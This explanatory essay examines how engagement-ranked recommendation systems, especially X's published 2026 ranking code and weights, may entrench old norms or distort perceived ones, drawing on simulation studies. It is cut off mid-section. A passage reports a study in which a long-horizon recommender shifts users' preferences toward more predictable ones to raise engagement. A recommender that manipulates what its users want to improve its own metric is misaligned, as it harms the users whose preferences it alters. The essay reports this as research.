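# How recommendation systems trained on past data shape what counts as acceptable, and what that means for public deliberation

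## How recommendation systems learn, and what makes something seem acceptable

A recommendation system is software that chooses and orders items for a user by predicting how that user will respond to them. These systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, and determine much of what billions of people see each day. They base their predictions on people's past clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, which the industry calls *engagement*. One concern is their effect on norms. People learn from a feed what others do, what others approve of and which questions are still open to argument, and software that learns from past behaviour might skew what they learn. Researchers disagree about whether it does so, and by how much, and much of the disagreement concerns how the software works.

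In an invented example, the mother of a nine-year-old boy opens X one evening and finds a post calling parents negligent if they let a child walk to school alone. She replies that this is nonsense. She sees similar posts most evenings after that, some with thousands of likes. Two weeks later she tells her sister that "everyone now says" a nine-year-old should not walk alone, and she starts driving him. She has not asked any other parents at the school. Her evidence is a few dozen posts, and its quality depends on how they reached her feed.

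### How a post reaches the screen

X is the easiest large platform to study, because it has published more of its ranking code than its rivals have. The company, then still Twitter, put a version of its feed algorithm on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2023, but Social Media Today noted that it never updated that code. By early 2026 the platform was running a different system, which X's owner, Elon Musk, described as "purely AI". PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X released code for this system on 20 January 2026. X added a small working model in May and, on 13 August, published the numerical weights missing from the earlier releases. Meta's *Ranking and Content* describes a similar design for Facebook, in which the system gathers the available posts, considers thousands of signals and predicts what the user will find most interesting.

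When a user opens the app, the system looks up her recent actions and the accounts she follows, then collects candidates, the posts it might show her. X (2026), in the guide that accompanies its code, describes two main sources. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts she follows, and Phoenix searches the rest of the network. Phoenix uses two neural networks. One converts the user's features and history into a long list of numbers (an embedding), and the other converts each post into a list of the same length. Phoenix then measures fit by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the August code, puts the whole pool at a few thousand posts. The system cannot show her a post outside this pool, however she would have reacted to it. Filters then remove duplicates,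 old posts, posts she has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked.

The system then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, takes in the sequence of her past actions together with the candidate posts. For each post, it outputs a probability for every action she might take, such as liking it, replying, reposting, lingering over it, following the author, marking it "not interested", muting or blocking the author, or reporting it. The May guide lists fifteen such actions, and the August code has about sixty by the blogger's count. X adapted the network from Grok-1, a language model from the AI company xAI. Older systems relied on features that engineers designed by hand, which meant someone decided in advance what was worth measuring. X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered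 feature and most heuristics", so the estimate of what suits a user now rests on the record of what she and others did.

The transformer cannot compare candidate posts with each other while it scores them, so each post's score depends only on that post and the user's context. X's stated reasons for this design are that scores stay consistent from batch to batch and that the system can store and reuse them. The design matters for the mother's inference because nothing in this part of the calculation measures the feed as a whole, or whether the posts she sees add up to a fair picture of what parents think.

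The system then reduces the probabilities to a single number for each post:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of that action)

The sum includes every action, with positive weights for actions the company wants to encourage and negative weights for those it takes as signs of displeasure. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report on the August release, lists the main weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link, against −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting and −234 for a report.

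The weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already done so. Some readers therefore misread the last figure when they concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, and X's developers added a note to the code a day later to correct this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight, the chance of a report would hardly affect the result.

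### What the weights decide

Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves. Suppose only three actions count, with a weight of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −20 for hiding a post. Post A is a friendly piece about children who cycle to school. The model gives the mother a 0.10 chance of liking it, a 0.01 chance of replying and a 0.001 chance of hiding it. Post B is another attack on negligent parents, and its probabilities are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.004. Then:

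- Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.01) − (20 × 0.001) = 0.18
- Post B: (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.03) − (20 × 0.004) = 0.26

Post B ranks higher because she is more likely to reply to it, even though she is less than half as likely to like it and four times as likely to hide it.

This result depends on the weights. If X's August weights replace the invented ones, with "not interested" standing in for hiding, the order reverses, with post A scoring about 0.057 and post B just below zero. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X adds 15 to the reply weight, bringing it to 20, when the author and viewer follow each other and the post is original. In those cases, the order reverses again.

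| Weights for like, reply, hide | Post A | Post B | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: 1, 10, −20 | 0.18 | 0.26 | B |
| X, August 2026: 0.5, 5, −43.2 | 0.057 | −0.003 | A |
| X, August 2026, mutual followers: 0.5, 20, −43.2 | 0.207 | 0.447 | B |

So the published weights alone are not enough to determine whether X's feed favours provocation. That depends on the probabilities, which come from a model that X trains on private logs (it released synthetic data in their place).

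The weights also change. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted when discussing the 2023 formula that platforms adjust such numbers frequently. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the early December 2026 release, Mick gives weights of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". The penalty had grown in four steps since August, but the like weight rose proportionally more, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the like weight to about 79 times. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies. By X's description, such a post gets no score for its predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that this part was already running. If it is, some posts like B would lose the reply score that had raised their ranking.

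The system then adjusts the total score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes how it compresses negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, below all other posts. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent and a third keeps less, down to a floor of 25 per cent. One post from a little-known author may move up to around fifteenth place, and a last step spreads out posts that resemble each other. These late steps consider the feed as a set, but they do so to reduce repetition. They would break up a solid block of attacks on negligent parents, but a post or two every evening could still get through. The system picks fifty posts, runs final safety checks and shows thirty-five.

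The mother's reply joins the action history that the transformer uses for later requests, so her own feed can change quickly, once the scores that the system stores for three minutes have expired. Her behaviour affects predictions for other people more slowly, through retraining on new logs. According to comments in X's code cited by Antipov, a user's negative reaction mostly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. A system's choices shape behaviour, which then becomes its next training data, in a cycle called a feedback loop.

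### Norms, the Overton window and deliberation

When the mother says that "everyone now says" children should not walk alone, she mixes two beliefs that social psychologists distinguish. A descriptive norm is a belief about how common a behaviour is, such as how many parents at the school let a nine-year-old walk. An injunctive norm is a belief about whether others approve, such as whether those parents would think less of her for allowing it. The two often differ. Most drivers know that speeding is common and that many people disapprove of it. A feed contains evidence of both, since the number of posts on a theme suggests how widespread something is, while the likes and the tone of the replies suggest whether people approve. But this is evidence only about what people post and how they react to posts, and any conclusion about what the neighbours think is the reader's own inference.

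Norm misperception means being wrong about what other people do or approve of, and it can arise without anyone lying. Suppose that one in ten of the candidate posts about walking to school condemns parents like her, and that the same share of people in her town disapprove. If ranking lifts those posts until they make up four in ten of the ones she sees, and she treats the feed as a fair sample, she will think disapproval is four times as common as it is. These numbers are invented, and ranking is only one possible cause of this error. People with strong views post more than people without them, so the candidate posts may be unrepresentative before any software ranks them, and people got false impressions of their neighbours from newspapers and gossip long before there were feeds.

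The Overton window is the range of views that the mainstream treats as politically acceptable at a given time. It was named after Joseph Overton, an analyst at the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, by his colleagues. A proposal to fine parents whose children walk alone might lie outside the window one year and inside it five years later. The window depends heavily on injunctive norms, because politicians and ordinary speakers judge what they can safely say by what they expect others to tolerate. It could therefore shift while private opinion stayed the same, if enough people misjudged what others would tolerate.

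Public deliberation is debate in which citizens exchange reasons about shared questions and may change their views. A school meeting about whether young pupils need an adult with them is a small example. Misperceiving norms can damage deliberation, since a parent who believes the matter is closed may stay at home or keep quiet. But deliberation requires more than accurate beliefs about norms. People also have to encounter reasons they had not considered, often from those they disagree with, and the mother's angry reply did contribute to an argument. Drawing replies does not by itself make a feed bad for deliberation. The effect depends on what the replies contain and whether anyone on either side learns from them.

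### Where the past comes in

People who object that these systems "learn from past data" may be objecting to the logged behaviour, the human labels, or the choice of target. These are easy to confuse, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Logged behaviour is the record of who clicked, liked, replied and scrolled past. It holds reactions only to what people actually saw, much of which an earlier version of the system had picked for them. Patterns in the record can also become patterns in the feed without anyone having written a rule. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* argues that removing hand-made rules moved X's decisions about promotion and demotion out of readable code and into billions of learned parameters, so the model could push down posts with links without an auditor finding any such policy in the code. The claim about links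 is an inference, and the August weights include a small positive one, 0.2, for a click on an external link. But whether or not the model demotes links, someone reading the formula can see which responses X rewards but not which posts the model has learned to expect them from.

Human labels are judgements people have made about examples, such as that a post is spam or an insult. Engineers train classifiers on these labels and use the output to hide posts or limit their spread. A toxicity classifier, for example, scores how rude, hateful or hostile a text is. The labels reflect the standards that the people who applied them held at the time. X's visibility system uses a long list of categories, including abuse, incitement to hatred and violent speech. Antipov explains that posts in some categories stay visible to the author's followers but are no longer recommended to strangers. xAI's language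 model Grok now does part of the sorting at X, and that part depends on human judgements less directly, through the text and ratings used to train Grok.

A recommendation system also inherits its target, which is what it should maximise, but people choose the target rather than deriving it from the logs. In the table above, the predicted behaviour was the same all three times, and the winners differed only because the weights changed. Companies settled on engagement largely because they could measure it. Ziv Epstein, a researcher now at MIT, explained in *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, "Engagement is easy to measure, so the platforms use it".

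In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 X users about nineteen basic values, from humility to hedonism. They then scored the posts in each person's algorithmic "For You" feed, and in the feed of accounts the person followed, against the same values. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to appear in the For You feed than posts in line with them.

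Stanford HAI attributes this to people engaging more with content they disagree with. Epstein gives a narrower and more plausible account in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. The meaningful mismatch between users' values and the posts they engaged with appeared when they replied. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of interactions but had an outsized influence on what came next. That would fit a formula in which a reply weighs ten times as much as a like, and it resembles what happened to the mother. However, the comparison covers only the contents of feeds, not what the participants came to believe about other people.

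The idea of a considered preference underlies the argument over targets. A considered preference is what a person would want after reflection, with good information and real options, as opposed to what their clicks reveal. A survey of values captures this slightly better than a log of replies, though people may describe themselves too favorably in surveys.

The main camps in the debate over feeds and norms differ over which of these inheritances to blame, if any. One camp fears that a system trained on past behaviour keeps reproducing the norms in its records and so makes them harder to change. Critics of engagement ranking blame the target, arguing that promoting whatever provokes a reaction gives people a false idea of what others do and approve of. Others object that filters trained on human labels hold everybody to the standards of the group that supplied the labels. Sceptics answer that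 feeds mostly show people what they choose to follow, click and look for, and that ranking adds little.

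## The case that learning from past behaviour entrenches old norms

A recommendation system's logs cover only what it has shown, so a view that starts out ahead can stay ahead. Suppose people in a town once clicked mostly on posts saying that a nine-year-old needs an adult on the way to school. The system shows more of those posts, collects more clicks on them and treats the clicks as further evidence of what people want. Parents who would have liked the opposite view see too little of it for the data to reflect that. This is entrenchment: a norm becomes harder to change because the system keeps reproducing it. It can happen without anyone being biased, because the norm only has to be ahead when the logs begin, and the norm can keep its lead after the support that produced it has gone.

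### How a small lead grows

Take two norms that users like equally, "needs an adult" and "can walk alone". The first starts with 55 per cent of clicks because posts about it arrived earlier, and the second has 45 per cent. Since people like both equally, each norm's share of clicks in any round equals its share of exposure. Now suppose the system sets exposure in proportion to the square of each norm's share of clicks in the previous round. If s is the leader's share, then:

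next share = s² ÷ (s² + (1 − s)²)

If one norm about children walking to school starts with a 55 per cent share and its rival with 45 per cent, the first round raises the leader's share to 0.3025 ÷ (0.3025 + 0.2025), or 60 per cent. Each round squares the ratio between the two norms, so the lead grows quickly. After four rounds the leader has 96 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind.

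| How the system sets exposure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past share | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| In proportion to the square of past share | 55% | 60% | 69% | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| Squared, but with 20% of exposure split evenly | 55% | 58% | 62% | 69% | 76% | 89% |

All three systems learn from the past, but only the squared rules enlarge the lead, so how entrenched a norm becomes depends on how sharply the ranking concentrates attention. If the platform splits a fifth of exposure evenly, the leader still settles near 89 per cent. Under this rule, the platform would have to split half of all exposure evenly before the lead disappeared.

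Mathematicians have studied a general version of this model, in which an item's exposure depends on its past share of clicks raised to some power. As *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) explains, clicks on two items even out if the power is below 1, and eventually all go to one item if it is above 1. If the power is exactly 1, the share fluctuates because people click somewhat at random, then settles at an unpredictable level, so the 55 per cent in the table is only an average. The economist Brian Arthur used the same mathematics to explain how one technology can capture a market. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* calls the outcome a "random monopoly" and notes that the winner may be the inferior product.

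*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which a minority that kept to its own convention won over the whole group once it reached about 25 per cent. Under the squared rule, a norm with 25 per cent of clicks gets 10 per cent of exposure, so someone judging from the feed would think the minority less than half its real size, just when it was large enough to win over the group. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) presents a model in which making adopters more visible lowers the share of early adopters needed for collective change, so hiding them should raise it. Contested moral norms may need a larger minority than the convention in the experiment did.

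No platform is known to use a squared rule. A feed that sorts posts by score and shows only the top few dozen concentrates attention more than one that picks posts at random. But a personalised feed such as X's can keep showing minority views to users who respond to them.

### What simulated users did

Researchers outside the platforms can rarely retrain a live system, so much of the work on feedback loops uses simulated users. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived at every step, and each user picked one item, guided by taste and by how high the system had ranked it. The researchers trained one version of the system once, after 50 steps, and retrained another at every step for 90 steps, using everything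 users had done so far. They measured the overlap between similar users' choices by dividing the number of items both users in a pair had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. For comparison, they also ran a system that was given every user's true tastes.

When the system was trained only once, users' behaviour became slightly more alike than their tastes warranted, and then the effect faded. When the system was retrained repeatedly, the effect grew with each cycle and users got no extra benefit. The losses were unequal, and the users who benefited least from the recommendations had generally moved closest to their nearest neighbour's behaviour. Because their tastes had not changed, an observer who inferred norms from these users' behaviour would have overestimated how far they agreed.

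In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with about a million real film ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. Women made up 28 per cent of the users and had supplied a quarter of the ratings. The researchers had three algorithms recommend films for 20 rounds, adding simulated choices to each user's profile after every round. Over time, the algorithms recommended more popular films on average and fewer different films across all users. Women's profiles moved towards the starting average of the whole, mostly male population, and changed more from their own starting point than men's profiles did.

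Mansoury and colleagues stress that the change in the system's picture of women's tastes does not necessarily mean the tastes themselves changed. Their simulation probably exaggerates the drift, because a film's chance of being picked depended only on its place in the list. Real women can skip a highly ranked film if they dislike the look of it.

In later simulations, people can ignore the recommendations. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase records and found that the feedback loop broadened what each person bought while concentrating total demand on a few popular items. The same group's *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) added listening records from the music site Last.fm and compared eight algorithms, retraining them monthly over two simulated years. It also varied how often people took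 the system's suggestion, from never to always.

On the Amazon data, most algorithms concentrated demand more when people followed their suggestions more often. With one algorithm, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a single item takes all the sales, rose from 0.71 when people never followed the suggestions to 0.95 when they always did. On Last.fm the coefficient changed little, and the top tracks gained plays mainly because existing listeners repeated them. In both cases the rise in concentration slowed over time and appeared to be levelling off, whereas under the squared rule it rose to 100 per cent.

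Simulated people who followed recommendations more often had more varied habits at the end of the two years than those who followed them less, but everyone's habits narrowed over that time. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the feedback loop, but it followed a similar course no matter how often people took the suggestions, even when they never did. When simulated people choose for themselves in this model, 80 per cent of the items they consider are either generally popular or things they have bought before. Some of the narrowing must therefore come from the model's assumptions about people rather than from the recommender.

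Recommendation algorithms do not always make minorities less visible. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested five algorithms that recommend new connections in a social network. Four of them mostly left the minority's visibility unchanged, though they sometimes reduced it. The fifth often raised or lowered it drastically.

### People at the margins

Women were outnumbered in the MovieLens simulation's data, but Stinson (2021) argues in *Algorithms are not neutral* that better data would not solve the problem, because the method itself is biased. Stinson's example is collaborative filtering, which recommends to each person whatever people with similar records have liked. It has trouble recommending new items, since nobody has a record of liking them yet. It favours popular items, which appear in so many records that they match almost everyone. And because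 it learns from reactions to its own recommendations, it keeps collecting evidence about the items it already favours. Stinson calls the result a "small c" conservative bias, meaning a bias towards whatever is already established, whatever its politics. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) returns to the claim that algorithms themselves can be biased.

People with unusual records lose the most. The system bases its predictions on people with similar histories, and it has thousands of close matches for someone with common interests but few for someone with a rare combination, so it relies on people who resemble them less. For example, a family that has just moved from a country where six-year-olds walk to school alone may have few people nearby who share both their language and their views on children, so their feed fills up with what the local majority likes. Stinson adds that people at the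 edges of a statistical distribution are often already marginalised in society, so a statistical bias can become discrimination without anyone intending it.

This argument explains how a system could favour established norms even if every click in its records were honest. It is weaker as a case that recommendation systems are worse than the alternatives. A local newspaper also prints what most of its readers like, and it cannot find the forty other families in the country who share one family's outlook, as a personalised feed sometimes can. Researchers can also reduce the bias, for example by giving popular items less weight. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data could make simulated users less alike and serve them better.

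The problem may extend beyond older recommenders. One of the methods Chaney and colleagues tested was matrix factorization, a standard form of collaborative filtering. It scores items with the same arithmetic that X uses to find candidate posts across the network. This similarity does not show how strong the bias is on X, which would have to be measured on the live system.

### When the feed changes what people want

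Stinson's argument holds even if people's preferences never change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that if what people see changes what they want, a company that chooses a recommender also chooses how its users' preferences will develop, whether it means to or not. A short-sighted system picks whatever will get the best response now, but one trained to maximise engagement over a long period can get more of it by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, for instance because people who hold them behave more predictably.

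Carroll and colleagues simulated users who began with similar preferences, in a setting where people with certain other preferences made more predictable choices. The long-horizon system shifted users' preferences strongly away from where they started, and the short-sighted system shifted them less. The long-horizon system scored higher on engagement, 7.49 to 5.71. But when the researchers scored the same choices by users' initial preferences, the long-horizon system's total was −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the short-sighted system.

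Carroll and colleagues then retrained the long-horizon system with a penalty for moving people too far from their initial preferences and from the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. Engagement fell to 5.28, and the score measured by initial preferences rose to 6.21. The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ.

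These results support only part of the entrenchment argument. A system that moves people towards predictable preferences would preserve an old norm if conventional people were the easiest to predict, but undermine it if followers of a new movement were easier to predict. The remedy could also entrench norms, because a system penalised for every departure from users' initial preferences would hold users to the norms they started with. Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a "very crude" reference point and do not want a system that tries to keep preferences static.

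Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, give a commercial reason for keeping minority views in circulation. In their model, what someone picks from a menu depends on what they have picked before, so early recommendations can have effects that the platform cannot later reverse. They prove that no algorithm can be sure of keeping up with the best fixed way of choosing menus. However, an algorithm can learn to do nearly as well as the best sufficiently varied mix of items, provided that users always have some chance of picking each item they see and that their habits follow a learnable pattern. Variety helps because it keeps users' preferences from shifting so far that the platform cannot shift them back.

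*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), models how a personal AI assistant can anchor people to their own past. The mechanism resembles a feed that learns a user's tastes. The assistant keeps a running estimate of the user's values, updates it at a rate λ, and pulls the user towards it with strength α. Experience also pulls the user, with strength w, towards the values that suit current conditions, which keep changing.

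Suppose conditions change at a steady speed v. Leaving out random variation and differences between people, one can solve the equations for how far users' values trail behind:

lag = (v ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ)

With no assistant, α is zero and the lag is v ÷ w. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.1, the lag is six times as long. People's values still change in this version, but they lag further behind, and an assistant that learns faster shortens the lag. The full model also contains what Tomašev and colleagues call trust traps. People use an assistant more when its estimate matches their values, so they can keep relying on it while both the estimate and their values fall behind the world around them. Feeds that respond to a user's latest actions within minutes, as X's does, may do better than this example suggests.

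### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a feedback loop between chatbots and their users can fix a whole population on a false belief. Chatbots learn from what people write and then influence what people write next. In the paper's mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes noisy private measurements and tells the chatbot their current estimate and their confidence in it. The chatbot pools these reports and shares the result with everyone, and each person combines it with their own measurements.

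People treat a chatbot's answer as independent evidence when it already reflects their own earlier reports, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The chatbot then learns from their overconfident reports and repeats them in its answers, which people again count as new evidence.

A trust matrix records how much weight each participant gives to another's stated confidence. Zero means ignoring it and 1 means taking it at face value. With one chatbot and two people, it looks like this:

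| Who is listening | To the chatbot | To person A | To person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Person A | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Person B | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

Here λ₁ and λ₂ measure trust and are unrelated to the learning rate above. One of the N participants is the chatbot, and the other N − 1 are people. If the chatbot broadcasts one unit of confidence, each person takes up λ₂ of it, and the chatbot then takes back λ₁ of what each person holds. Each trip round the loop therefore multiplies the confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If that product is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount at each step, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer that early noise happened to favour. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth with probability 1 when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and with probability 0 when it is greater.

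With 101 participants (100 people and the chatbot), the condition for lock-in becomes 100λ₁λ₂ > 1, so trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough. With millions of users, much weaker trust would be enough if it stayed constant as the group grew. But trust may fall in larger groups. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, observing that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the chatbot gave each of the 100 people a weight of one hundredth, 100λ₁λ₂ would shrink to λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Lock-in is also harder to reach in a fully personalised system, where one person interacts with one machine. N is then 2, and the condition becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, which mild trust cannot meet.

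It is also unclear how well the model fits norms, because it concerns a quantity with a true value. A descriptive norm has one, such as the number of parents at a school who let their nine-year-olds walk alone. Whether other parents approve is also a fact, but harder to measure. The question of whether children *should* walk alone may have no true answer for a group to get wrong. Even where there is a fact, people's beliefs can change it. If enough parents wrongly conclude that nobody lets children walk alone any more, they will stop letting their own children do it, and the belief will become true. The model does not cover this case, which may be worse than the one it covers, because anyone who surveyed the parents later would find no error to correct.

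Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played members of the public. Each held an opinion on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the agents how far to trust the authority, and the agents received no outside evidence. The simulation shows that the loop can work through ordinary language, though it is weak evidence of how people would behave.

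For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They arranged the concepts in these conversations in a tree and measured diversity by how far apart the concepts in users' messages tended to be, focusing mainly on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have been learning to exploit the models' versatility, and they call the evidence on the overall trend ambiguous.

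Qiu and colleagues found stronger evidence when the website switched to new versions of a model. At all three switches they could test, the trend in diversity bent downwards on their main measure. In a separate analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures showed a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant. However, a change in a new version's style or abilities could alter what people write without any recycling of beliefs. Qiu and colleagues describe the findings as early-stage evidence.

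An attempt to remove the double-counting mechanism provides better support for it. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes tests of language models trained to discount reports that merely repeat earlier ones. Each round of the simulated loops added one AI report and up to three human repetitions of it, but no new evidence. The training reduced drift and related errors by an average of 65 to 77 per cent in one family of models and 79 to 91 per cent in another. The humans were simulated too, but the result suggests that a system that tracked the sources of its evidence would be much harder to lock in.

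### New posts and fresh data

New posts and repeated retraining on new logs do not necessarily remove old patterns from a feed. In a simulation by Chaney and colleagues, ten new items arrived at every step and users still became more alike. A new post can also express an old norm, and new data still reflect the old model's choices if they record reactions to posts that it selected.

An experiment on a short-video platform shows how this can happen. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign meant to get people to bed. Between one and five in the morning, the platform gave a randomly chosen group of users a boosted supply of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to sleep. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

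Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It had shown them so few that their reactions during ordinary use did not change its estimate, a condition the researchers call an "inaction zone". The short campaign supplied the missing reactions and corrected the error, and the system kept recommending related videos afterwards. Because the experiment was randomised, the evidence that the campaign increased use is solid, but the researchers inferred the explanation from how recommendations and behaviour changed. Although a taste for celebrities is not a norm, the same gap in the data could hide support for a view that the feed rarely shows.

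In the worked example, guaranteed exposure did little to even out two norms that people liked equally, but it makes an outdated norm far easier to replace. Suppose opinion in the town changes, and a post saying children can walk alone becomes more likely to get a click each time someone sees it. If exposure is proportional to past share, even a small advantage is eventually enough for the newer norm to overtake the old one. Under the squared rule, the advantage has to exceed the gap in past clicks. At 55 to 45, the newer norm must be more than 1.2 times as appealing as the old one. Four rounds later, at 96 to 4, it must be about 25 times as appealing. If a fifth of exposure is split evenly between the two norms, slightly more than 1.5 times is enough, however long the old norm has led.

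X's boost for posts by little-known authors is similar on a small scale, but those authors' views may be entirely conventional. Some effects of a feed can also outlast a change in the ranking. For example, X users keep following accounts that the algorithm first showed them.

Norms also change for reasons outside the feed. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when new laws sometimes came before changes in how much distance people expected each other to keep. A mother who talks to other parents at the school gate hears views that no recommendation system selected. The feedback loop can also reinforce new norms. If outrage draws more replies than agreement, a system that promotes posts with many replies could help a new, angry view overtake an established one, and the same feedback would then make the new view hard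 to dislodge.

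## The case that ranking for engagement distorts norms

Critics of engagement ranking worry more that it gives users a false picture of current norms than that it preserves old ones. They argue that the posts that draw the most reactions are unlike what most people think or say, so ranking posts by reactions misleads users about each other. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel, quoted by Lloyd (2026) in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror*, compares social media to "a funhouse mirror that creates a distorted reflection of society".

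This kind of error can arise without a feedback loop. Let p be the share of posts about walking to school that condemn parents who allow it, and suppose each of these posts draws r times as many reactions as a calm one. If the system shows posts in proportion to the reactions it expects, then:

share of the feed = (r × p) ÷ (r × p + 1 − p)

If p is 10 per cent and r is 6, a made-up value, condemnation fills 40 per cent of the feed the first time the mother opens the app. A platform could cancel condemnation's advantage by subtracting enough from a post's score when it predicts that users will hide the post or block its author.

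### How people learn from a feed

*Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks* (Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues, 2023) explains how such errors could spread. Nobody can test every belief alone, so people learn from others. They pay most attention to information that is prestigious, comes from their own group (the ingroup), or is moral or emotional, which the researchers abbreviate to PRIME. These habits are much older than social media feeds, and Brady explains in Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other* why they once served people well. Successful people were worth copying, and noticing who broke the rules helped a community punish them and keep cooperating.

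PRIME information catches people's attention and they react to it, so a system that ranks by predicted reactions will tend to promote it, even if nobody at the company intends this. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep ranking this way. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that platforms' experiments consistently show people with engagement-ranked feeds returning more often and staying longer than people with unranked ones. Users then see more PRIME information than they otherwise would, and some of it is unreliable because people can fake prestige online. Brady and colleagues use the term "functional misalignment" for this mismatch between people's habit of attending to such information, which helps them cooperate, and ranking that serves to hold their attention.

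Users then infer from the feed what is common and approved of, as the mother did. In Kellogg Insight's *Socialized by social media*, Brady says that amplification can make extreme views "seem more legitimate and widely held". The mother could avoid this mistake by allowing for the feed's tendency to promote quarrels. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments, with 7,295 participants, on how far people make that correction.

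A user who sees too many angry posts may also think each one is angrier than it is. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing their tweets, and compared the answers with other people's judgements. Observers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported.

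Finally, some users change what they post. A parent who lets her son walk to school may stop mentioning it, and another may join in the condemnation because it seems to be what decent parents do. Condemnation then makes up a larger share of the posts even before the system ranks them.

### Outrage on Twitter

The main evidence that people adjust their posts in this way comes from a study of Twitter, *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage, using 26,000 labelled tweets about five public controversies. A tweet counted as outraged if its author felt that someone had violated their morals, expressed emotions such as anger or disgust, and blamed somebody or wanted them punished. They then ran the classifier on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About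 half had tweeted about the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines had removed by force.

When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. The estimate accounts for the user's number of tweets, number of followers and feedback on other tweets. The effect is small, though it could add up over time, and it was larger among people with a shorter history on Twitter. Brady and colleagues suggest that long-standing users had already made their biggest adjustments.

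Users also conformed to the people around them. Those in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, and they responded less to likes, perhaps because they could already see what others in their network expected. But people who are already angry may choose to join these networks, so the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each.

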